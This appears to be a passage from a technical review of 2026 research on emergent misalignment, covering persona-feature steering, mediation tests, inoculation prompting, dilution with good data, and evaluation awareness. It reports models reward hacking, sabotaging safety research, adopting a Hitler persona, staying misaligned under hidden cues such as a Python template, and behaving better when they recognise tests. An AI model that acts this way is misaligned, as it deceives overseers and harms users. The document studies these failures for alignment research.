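Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the method to four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on good advice in the same field to cancel out changes due only to the subject. They read descriptions of the features that differed most, chose about 30 per model that seemed relevant, and steered with each. Every rate comes from 30 answers to each of eight questions.

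The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The ranges in the second column cover the three fields, and the last two columns give the strongest result for any single persona feature.

| Model | After training on bad advice | Aligned model, feature raised | Misaligned model, feature lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35 | 62 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28 | 35 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27 | 25 | 2 |
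| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27 | 16 | 4 |

In both Gemma models, raising one feature caused more misalignment than any of the training runs. The Gemma 3 feature that raised misalignment to 62% responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" version of itself, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. In Gemma 2, lowering a feature for villainous declarations reduced misalignment to 1% or less in all three fields.

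Steering might cause misalignment simply by disturbing the model. To check this, Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 features picked at random from the 200 that had risen most. At each feature's best strength, the random features made an average of 0.06% to 0.20% of answers misaligned, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. The averages for the chosen features are low because only about a fifth of them worked at all.

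This is good evidence that the successful features have a specific effect, especially because the researchers chose them by their descriptions before steering. But the published comparison leaves out Gemma 3, which produced the 62% result. It also covers only attempts to cause misalignment, so we don't know how often lowering a random feature would suppress misalignment.

### Web documents and synthetic answers

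If persona features come from pretraining, some of the pretraining text must have produced them. Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated 23 of their features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. As with influence scores, a match is only weak evidence that a document helped produce a feature, so they tested whether training on such documents could cause misalignment.

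For three of the features, they paired the matching documents with suitable questions, cleaned up the formatting and fine-tuned the models on the result. In the run with the most misalignment, 4.6% of answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents. Training on these pairs made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Training Gemma 2 on the pairs written for Gemma 3's feature made 10.8% of its answers misaligned.

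A matching subject is therefore not enough to cause misalignment. Either the question-and-answer form or a language model's phrasing also matters, but this experiment can't separate them because the synthetic pairs had both. If training on question-and-answer pairs that people wrote about the same villains also caused misalignment, the model's phrasing would not be essential. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of assistant instead of creating a new one. If so, the explanation "training raised the persona feature" leaves out an important part of what happened.

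Synthetic pairs based on random documents also caused some misalignment. At the same learning rate, they reached 4.0% in Gemma 3, compared with 10.4% for the matched documents, and 3.8% in Gemma 2, compared with 6.3%. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the matched content contributes most of the effect. That holds for Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the random documents alone produced more than half of it. They also used a harm score to select the matched documents but not the random ones, so the difference may come from the harmful content rather than the match with a feature. Applying the same harm score to documents that don't activate the feature would settle this.

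### From control to mediation

A feature *controls* a behavior if changing the feature changes the behavior. It *mediates* the effect of training if training changes the behavior by changing the feature. To get from control to mediation, a developer needs all of the following premises:

- Training raised the feature's activity.
- Raising the feature causes misalignment, and lowering it removes misalignment.
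- Steering changes the feature in much the same way as training did, and by a similar amount.
- Training would have caused much less misalignment if the feature had not changed.

Training raised the activity of most of these features, since the researchers picked them from lists of features that had risen. But Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much training had changed a feature's activity and how strongly steering with it affected behavior. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise was among the five that rose most in every field, yet steering with it made only 10% of answers misaligned. The feature for villainous declarations ranked between 74th and 330th by size of rise, but steering with it made about 36% of answers misaligned. In Gemma 3, steering with a feature for text that advocates lethal force made 12.5% of answers misaligned, even though training on bad security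 advice had lowered that feature's activity.

The persona explanation could still be right, because a feature that rises only slightly can matter more than features that rise further if it has a stronger effect on behavior. But a developer can't find the cause by listing the largest changes. A better estimate of each feature's contribution would combine how far training moved it with how much misalignment a change of that size causes.

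The evidence is mixed on whether features that cause misalignment when raised also suppress it when lowered. When Vetter and colleagues raised either of two Gemma 2 features, about 35% of answers became misaligned. Lowering one feature in the misaligned models reduced misalignment to 1% or less, while lowering the other left 10% to 15%. In Gemma 3, a feature about artificial intelligence and space colonization caused at most 4.4% misalignment, but it suppressed misalignment in two of the three fields better than the feature that had caused 62%.

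Successful suppression is also weak evidence about what went wrong. Raising a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%, about as much as lowering the villain feature did. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a clearer example, in which a steering direction taken from a Qwen model reduced unwanted behavior in a Llama model from 79 of 115 cases to 33. Yet directions borrowed from another model in this way failed every control test for specificity. Directions taken from the same model did better, differing from the controls in three of four model families.

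The premise that steering imitates training has the least support. Steering adds the same vector at every position in the text, at whatever strength has the most effect without making too many answers incoherent. Training changes a feature by different amounts at different words, and also changes thousands of other features. Steering causes 62% misalignment and training causes at most 35%, so steering probably pushed the feature harder than training did.

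*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) imitates training more closely, because it takes its steering directions from differences between the fine-tuned and original models on identical prompts. These directions also caused broad misalignment, but the effect grew with steering strength only up to a point, then declined as the text degenerated. The result therefore still depends on the strength a researcher chooses. A better test would copy the feature's activity from the fine-tuned model into the original one word by word, as in the flattery example, and count how many answers become misaligned.

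Even if that test succeeded, training could have produced the same result in other ways. Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training also damages a model's ability to represent different characters. They had several models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 characters. GPT-4o originally chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after training on secure code, and to 73% after training on insecure code instead. So much of the change comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind, but insecure code adds to it. If Costa and Vicente are right, lowering one persona feature might make a model's answers acceptable without repairing this damage.

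### Retraining with the features held in place

Whether training needed the feature is a question about a training run in which the feature didn't change, so the natural test is to carry out that run. A *mediation test* repeats the fine-tuning from the same starting weights on the same data, while keeping the feature's activity close to what the original model would have on each text. The share of the effect that depends on the feature is

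(misalignment after normal training − misalignment with the feature held) / (misalignment after normal training − original misalignment).

The researcher should also hold random features in place, to check that the restriction itself doesn't prevent misalignment. The model must still learn the narrow task, because if it never learns to give bad financial advice, we wouldn't expect it to become misaligned elsewhere.

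Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, came close to this test. They chose 20 features of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and repair misalignment through steering. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, with a penalty added to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of the squared harmful movements of the features)

A change is harmful if it moves a feature from its level in the original model in the direction associated with misalignment. A larger λ holds the features more firmly in place. The result was measured on 29 prompts that were not used to choose the features.

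Ordinary training made 40% of answers misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after the one with the penalty, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little added incoherence, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. The original model had no misalignment on these prompts, so this method prevented (38 − 3) / 38 = 92% of the misalignment that training would have added.

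Penalizing 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 that had shifted most reduced it only partly. The number of features also mattered, since misalignment dropped sharply only when the penalty covered about 13 or more. Penalizing only the last three features added before that drop had little effect. At least in this model, the effect depends on a group of features, so an explanation that names a single toxic persona would be too simple.

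The 92% applies to one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment returned, reaching about 32% after two passes in one run, while the penalized features stayed low. Copying the original model's activity into the penalized layer for each new word removed the misalignment again, so it still depended on that layer, but on other directions within it. Most of the misalignment depended on the penalized features early in training, but the same data could eventually produce it without them. A developer would therefore be wrong to promise that the model would stay safe as long as these features stayed low.

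Nadaf ran a stricter version on the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf found persona directions by comparing the model's activity on identical text under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model's score for giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn also fell, from 0.902 to zero. The experiment therefore can't show whether these directions cause bad behavior to spread to new subjects or are necessary for learning the bad advice at all.

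The timing of the removal also matters. When Nadaf removed the same directions from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only about 36%. Either the trained model has other ways to express its misalignment, or removing the directions afterward is a weaker intervention. So even if a feature was essential while a problem developed, suppressing it later may not remove the problem.

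The result also depends on exactly what the researcher holds fixed. Preventing training from changing certain weights along the persona directions barely affected misalignment, which was 26.6% compared with 26.7%. Pushing a feature down is different from holding it in place. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a smaller model *away* from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the constant push. With only one training run per condition, the experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that a failed attempt to suppress a feature doesn't prove the feature was unimportant.

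### Testing the repair

These experiments concern how misalignment develops, but a developer who has repaired a model needs to explain how it went away. The developer can run the same test in reverse by starting from the misaligned GPT-4o and repeating the repair with 120 examples of secure code while holding the toxic persona feature at its raised level.

If misalignment stayed high when the toxic persona feature was held in place during the repair, lowering that feature would be a necessary part of the repair. If misalignment still fell close to zero, the repair must work in some other way, for example by strengthening features connected with the assistant role. This is a realistic possibility, because raising one such feature in Llama cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues tracked the toxic persona feature during the repair but did not hold it in place, so their results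 are compatible with both outcomes. The answer would affect how the developer monitors the repaired model. If the repair works through the assistant features, misalignment could return because those features weaken, and a monitor that tracks only the toxic persona feature might miss it.

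## Inoculation prompting and dilution with good data

Steering a persona feature requires access to a model's internals, but developers can also fight emergent misalignment through ordinary training. They can mix good examples with the bad ones or train on good examples afterward. They can also use *inoculation prompting*, which means adding an instruction that requests or permits the bad behavior during training, then leaving it out when people use the model. All three methods can greatly reduce misalignment on standard tests, but experiments from 2026 show that the misalignment often returns when a prompt resembles the training data or the inoculation prompt.

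### Requesting a behavior to prevent it

Two teams introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied models that *reward hack*, or score well on a task without doing it properly. For example, a training prompt might ask for a function that finds the largest number in a list, and include one test, which checks that the function returns 9 when given 3, 9 and 4. The training answer is a function that returns 9 for every list. A model trained on many such pairs learns to reward hack.

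Wichers and colleagues kept the cheating answers but added a sentence to each prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", so that the cheating answer did what the prompt asked. When they removed the sentence after training, the model cheated less than one trained on the unmodified prompts. With two of the four sentences they tried, a small Qwen model solved more problems correctly than before training, although every answer it had trained on was a cheat.

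At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used the method to reduce the wider misalignment that can follow from reward hacking. They trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and the models that learned to reward hack also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers told the models in a training prompt that hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but showed much less of this wider misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the reduction as 75% to 90% and notes that Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude.

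Attempts to replicate this result outside Anthropic have had mixed success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests could be passed only by cheating. The model became broadly misaligned without an inoculation prompt, but with one it scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. However, they cite a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning as only partial.

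### Less left to learn

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Inoculation Prompting* that the added instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. The usual training loss does push less on less surprising answers, because its gradient contains the same factor (1 − *p*) that distorts influence scores, where *p* is the probability of the next word. Suppose a cheating word has a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 90% under a prompt that asks for cheating. The factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the same example pushes the weights toward cheating much less strongly.

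If Tan and colleagues are right, an inoculation prompt should work only if it makes the behavior more likely. This held in their experiments with insecure code. A prompt telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors prevented most of the emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded placebo, which said only that "users often ask you to write code", did not.

A meaningless prompt should also work once a model has learned to connect it with the behavior. Tan and colleagues taught a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob", then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" during this second training stopped the model from learning to speak Spanish generally, about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an instruction to use capitals, so the prediction only partly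 held.

Wichers and colleagues turned a similar idea into a formula:

T_after = T_before + k(T_data − T_prompted)

T measures how strongly a model shows some trait. T_before and T_after are the trait's levels before and after training, measured without the inoculation prompt. T_data is its level in the training answers, and T_prompted is the level that the inoculation prompt produces in the original model. The formula assumes that training raises the trait from T_prompted to T_data while the prompt is present, and that a share *k* of this change carries over to ordinary prompts.

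Suppose a model flatters people 20% of the time, 90% of the training answers are flattering, and *k* is 0.8. The table shows what the formula predicts.

| Prompt used in training | T_prompted | Flattery afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt as in use (k = 1) | 20% | 20 + 1 × 70 = 90% |
| Irrelevant instruction | 20% | 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 76% |
| Weak request for flattery | 30% | 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68% |
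| Strong request for flattery | 85% | 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 24% |
| Request that always works | 100% | 20 − 0.8 × 10 = 12% |

The formula predicts that the prompts that most strongly produce a behavior before training will also be best at preventing it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four of the five cases they tested. The fifth case was the small Qwen model that had learned to code better from cheating answers. None of the inoculation prompts made it cheat before training, so the formula predicts that they would work no better than irrelevant instructions, but they worked much better.

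Some individual prompts were also exceptions to the rule. Three instructions made a model highly sycophantic about its user's arithmetic but failed to inoculate it. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the prompt much less effective. Even when inoculation reduces this sycophancy, it may not produce the desired behavior. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a rebuilt version of the arithmetic test, inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's mistake and gave the right answer.

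The formula did correctly predict one side effect. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were empathetic and playful. A prompt that asked for playfulness stopped the model from learning to be playful, but also stopped it from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. When they trained it on answers that were playful and brief, a prompt that asked for brevity stopped it from learning to be brief, but it still learned most of the playfulness.

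### An explanation that suggested another fix

At least one member of the Wichers team changed their mind about why the method works. In a forum discussion titled *Inoculation prompting*, they explain that the original theory was that the model never learns to ignore instructions if the instructions match the behavior that training rewards. They now think the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona". In the formula, T_prompted is then higher than T_data, and training pushes the trait down.

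MacDiarmid and colleagues instead suggest that a model has learned from ordinary text to associate reward hacking with bad character, and that the inoculation prompt breaks this association. If so, convincing the model beforehand that hacking is acceptable should also help. Jose and Stastny tested this by training their Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favorably of hacking, even when challenged, and approved more of its own hacked answers.

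The model with the documents still became misaligned when it learned to hack, and more so than the model without them. Its training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined score, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. The documents had caused some misalignment before the reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left out the test that showed it.

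This doesn't refute the association theory. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents changed the model's statements about hacking without undoing the older association. They caution that they used one model, one set of tasks and a modest amount of text. Documents that linked hacking to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences, did affect what the model later learned. But a developer who trusted the theory and checked only the model's statements about hacking would have expected the documents to work.

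### Traits tied to a prompt

An inoculation prompt may also work simply because every training example starts with the same sentence, so the model can learn to behave as the examples do only when it sees that sentence. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this *conditionalization*. Unlike Tan and colleagues' explanation, it predicts that irrelevant sentences will help too, that wanted traits will disappear along with unwanted ones, and that varying the wording will weaken the effect.

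Riché and Warncke found some support for each prediction when they repeated and extended seven earlier set-ups. In several set-ups, irrelevant sentences, such as one about honey never spoiling, suppressed some of the traits. In one, they trained a model on playful French answers, and a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. When they worded the request in thousands of different ways, most of the French came back but playfulness increased only slightly. With insecure code, however, varying the wording removed all protection against emergent misalignment.

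There were exceptions. When the training answers were in Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences made the traits spread more widely. Each result came from a single training run. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the benefit in some cases, but they can't say how large a part. They still think that when inoculation works well, it does so mainly by suppressing the unwanted trait.

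In the formula, conditionalization makes *k* smaller than 1. In the flattery example, an irrelevant instruction reduces flattery from 90% to 76%, entirely through conditionalization. The strong request reduces it by another 52 points because it leaves the model less to learn. A placebo prompt, such as the irrelevant instruction, can therefore help separate the two explanations, although *k* may differ between prompts. Wichers and colleagues found that *k* was usually close to 1 in their experiments with GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests that conditionalization mattered little there.

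*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* gives two more reasons to think conditionalization is only part of the explanation. In models with 6.9 billion weights, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%, and prompts that requested the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection also remained when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back at test time. If the models had only tied their misalignment to the prompt, restoring it should have brought all of the misalignment back.

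### Mixing in good examples

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether diluting bad data removes misalignment or only ties it to a context. They mixed the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the mixture. They asked eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, and collected 100 answers to each from three separately trained models. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned.

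They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as text inside a Python template. Misalignment rose to 22.3%. The questions had nothing to do with programming, and the answers included the kinds of harmful advice and extreme opinions seen in ordinary emergent misalignment. With the template, GPT-4.1 trained on the same mix gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time.

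The amount of good data made surprisingly little difference. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions. With the template, the rate rose to 25.0%, only slightly higher than with more good data. A small share of good examples was therefore enough to make the model look safe on the standard questions.

The reason may be that none of the good examples showed a good answer to an ordinary question in a code-like format. They were conversations without code, so the model learned from them not to be malicious in ordinary conversation. A model could fit all its training data by being helpful in plain text and malicious wherever it saw signs of code.

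In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues clearly separated the bad data from the good by topic. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

### Good examples afterward

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good conversations, which worked much better. After 10,000 conversations, the model's answers to the standard questions were almost never misaligned. With the Python template, about ten of 2,400 answers (0.41%) were misaligned. These came from two of the eight questions, and the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

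The result supports a strong claim about the fix's effect and a slightly weaker claim that it removed the behavior, since a little of the behavior survived in the one context the researchers knew to check. It also suggests that Wang and colleagues could test the model they repaired with about 120 examples of secure code by asking it general questions in a code-like format and seeing whether its misalignment is still close to zero.

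Training on good conversations worked less well in Anthropic's more realistic setting. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their reward-hacking models further safety training based on human feedback. Misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled a chat, as the safety training did, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

The table shows how much one cue can change the result for models trained by Dubiński and colleagues.

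| Model and training | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code in good data | Python template | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Python template | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Answer is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

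The last row changes how to interpret the educational control that Betley and colleagues used. The code's apparent purpose matters, but the educational framing also became a cue for GPT-4.1. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

### Opposite instructions with the same effect

Inoculation prompts can become cues too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Some misaligned behavior returned when they tested it with harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Harmless prompts make a better test because an instruction to be evil could make almost any model behave badly. The same prompts did not produce misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code, so the inoculated model must have kept something from its training.

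They also used a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question asks for a particular format. It contains 90 answers that match Hitler's biography and about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions that asked for that format. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this in nine of ten training runs, as long as the test had no system prompt.

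When the inoculation prompt was put back, nearly every answer named Hitler. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did in up to 90% of answers, although the models differed only in the random settings of their training runs. A developer who tested only one of them could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about the others.

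A different inoculation prompt, which mentioned a well-known 20th-century person, worked better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two prompts as illustrations of what can happen, so these results can't show how often inoculation fails this way.

### Why one test result fits two explanations

After any of these fixes, a developer might say that the model is no longer misaligned. The trait may have gone, or the model may show it only in certain contexts. Both possibilities would produce the same drop on a test whose prompts never include the right cue. If a share *s* of prompts contain the cue, the average rate of misalignment is

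s × (rate with the cue) + (1 − s) × (rate without it).

On the standard questions, *s* is zero, so the rate with the cue doesn't affect the result. Suppose a developer puts the GPT-4o model trained on data with 20% insecure code into a programming tool where half the requests ask for code-like answers. If the experiment's rates hold there, about 11% of answers will be misaligned, even though the rate on the standard questions was below 0.4%.

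If even one cue brings out the trait, and the original model behaves well with the same cue, then training did not remove the trait. Failing to find such a cue is much weaker evidence that training removed it, because the developer may have tried the wrong ones. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask for Python because they knew what was in the bad data. A developer who doesn't know that some bad examples slipped into the training data would have little reason to try that.

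A developer can truthfully say that adding good examples caused the drop in malicious answers to the standard questions. But if the model has only learned in which contexts to be helpful, the developer can't truthfully say that the good examples made it less malicious in general.

If models tie bad behavior to a prompt because they have seen too few alternatives, adding alternatives should narrow the range of cues that trigger it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) develops a method that keeps the inoculation prompt on examples of bad behavior and pairs clean examples with neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions that contradict the inoculation prompt. The model therefore sees good behavior after sentences like those that triggered bad behavior in the work of Dubiński and colleagues.

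### On-policy answers and written reasoning

Anthropic's training differed from these experiments in ways that could make inoculation work better. In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on answers it wrote itself, which makes the training *on-policy*. MacDiarmid and colleagues also had their models write out reasoning before each answer. Dubiński and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning, so they tested both differences with fine-tuning.

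Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. When another model had written the wrong answers, restoring this prompt made 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and neither a harmless variant of the prompt nor an opposite one caused any misalignment. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

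This fits the idea that inoculation leaves less to learn. If a model wrote the bad answers under the inoculation prompt, that prompt can already elicit them. Mallen, a member of the Wichers team, raises the related puzzle of why general inoculation prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on ready-made answers seems to need prompts that describe the misbehavior closely.

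Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's answers, with and without that model's written reasoning. Restoring the inoculation prompt caused a misalignment rate of 18.4% after training on the answers alone, but only 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning. They suggest that the reasoning acts as a longer form of inoculation because it presents the bad answer as something the user asked for.

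But most of the drop doesn't depend on training on that explanation. Training on only the final answers, with empty reasoning markers, still lowered the rate to 6.3%, preserving 12.1 of the 15.3 points, or 79% of the improvement. The markers may have helped, or the other model may have written different answers because it had reasoned first. Training on the same answers without the markers would distinguish these possibilities.

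These results make Anthropic's success more plausible but don't show that its models lost the trait. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the 75% to 90% reduction without the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't show how the models would behave with it. They also rewrote finished episodes to include an inoculation prompt and fine-tuned a model on them. This training was not on-policy, and the model remained misaligned, especially when it worked as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues add that reward hacking may be easier to inoculate against than insecure code or a Nazi persona, because models associate it less strongly with evil.

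### Cues that put the model in a similar state

It is hard to guess from a prompt's wording whether it will bring a behavior back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a better predictor in the model's activations. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

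They then tried many other system prompts and recorded the model's activity just before it started each answer. For each prompt, they measured how closely the direction of this activity matched that of the average activity on the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and misalignment was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. The correlations were lower, at 0.67 and 0.51, when they instead measured how similar the prompts were in meaning.

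The difference was greater for a harmless trait, writing in capitals. In models inoculated against it, the return of capitals had a correlation of about 0.9 with similarity of internal activity and a slightly negative correlation with similarity of meaning. An instruction not to use capitals is close in meaning to an instruction to use them, so a measure of meaning can easily be misleading here.

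Kwon and colleagues say their results are correlational and don't establish that the similar activity causes the effect. Some of their prompts, such as "You give bad advice", request bad behavior directly. These could raise misalignment and make the activity resemble that produced by the training examples, even if the resemblance has no effect on the answers. Subtracting the original model's misalignment rate under each prompt would help correct for this. A stronger test would use activation patching to copy the activity from a run with a harmless prompt into a run with a prompt that brings misalignment back. If the answers became safe, the activity would be part of the mechanism.

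Even without such a test, a developer could use the measure to rank thousands of possible system prompts and focus testing on those that bring the model closest to its state during inoculated training.

### Inoculation without a prompt

If inoculation works by leaving the model less to learn, the bad behavior doesn't have to come from a prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) supply it with an *adapter* in *Inoculation Adapters*. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model and later removed. They first train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and train a second on data that contains both wanted and unwanted traits. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The developer discards the first adapter before releasing the model and keeps the second.

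Across nine set-ups, this method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly on average than inoculation prompting, but it preserved less of the wanted ones. The margins of error were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. As a control, Riché and colleagues replaced the first adapter with random weights of the same overall size, and this gave no protection. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some protection, perhaps because the model tied part of what it learned to that adapter's presence. These controls are good evidence that most of the benefit comes from supplying the unwanted trait itself.

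The method also worked where no prompt could produce the trait. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text in a cipher it didn't know, hoping it would learn to write in French without learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't write in the cipher on request. When an adapter learned the cipher first, the released model wrote in French but didn't reliably learn the cipher.

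In three set-ups where inoculation prompting had left unexpected cues, the researchers found none added by the basic adapter method. They tried prompts that contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. An automated auditor also searched for harmful prompts and found none that worked better on the treated model than on the original, but the researchers describe this result as weak evidence. Two variants of the method preserved more of the wanted traits but left more cues, though these were weaker than those left by inoculation prompting.

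Riché and colleagues argue that discarding the adapter gives a principled reason to expect the trait to be gone, because it removes the context that the model might have tied the trait to. But the trait could remain in a form that no ordinary prompt triggers. A developer could check by fine-tuning the released model and the original on the same few bad examples. If the released model picks up the trait much faster, some of the trait probably survived.

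Inventing a new word for the training context has been less successful. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 120 billion weights that AI systems may misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a word that appears nowhere else. They then trained it on risky advice in that mode. Outside the mode, misalignment on questions unlike the training data was 17%, compared with 41% for a model that saw the same prompts but had never learned what the word meant. However, prompts similar to the training prompts still caused some misalignment without the word, and ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well.

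### Whether the fixes are still worth using

Tan and colleagues originally claimed in their paper's title that inoculation can "suppress" traits at test time. *Inoculation Prompting*, as published at the 2026 ICLR conference, says inoculation can "reduce trait expression", which fits the later evidence better.

Dubiński and colleagues say all three fixes may still be beneficial if developers understand their limits, because the fixes often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and also reduce it when cues are present. The case is strongest for later training on good examples. They report that GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when prompts evoked programming. Later training on 10,000 good conversations left 0.41% of answers misaligned, a very large improvement even though the cue still worked.

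The balance for inoculation prompting depends more on which prompts the model will receive. The Hitler persona appeared in 31% of answers without inoculation and almost never with it, but it appeared in nearly all answers when the inoculation prompt was used again. A developer who uses this method should therefore keep the inoculation prompt out of the released product and test the system prompts that customers are likely to write, including those that tell the model to behave well.

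## Checking whether the behavior improved or only the test result

A fishing trip or a Python template can bring out bad behavior in a model that otherwise looks safe, and signs of a test can bring out good behavior. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model mentions it. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its scores can improve without its behavior improving in ordinary use.

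### A better score from a model that noticed the tests

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports results from an automated auditor, a language model that stages difficult situations for the model under test. Sonnet 4.5's overall score for misaligned behavior was more than 50% better than that of Claude Sonnet 4, the previous best. But in about 13% of the auditor's conversations, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested or refused because it suspected a trick.

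Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, examined an early version and found strategic deception in none of its tasks, compared with up to 12% for other models. The model referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it had recognized the test. Apollo therefore wrote that it could not rule out that the low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

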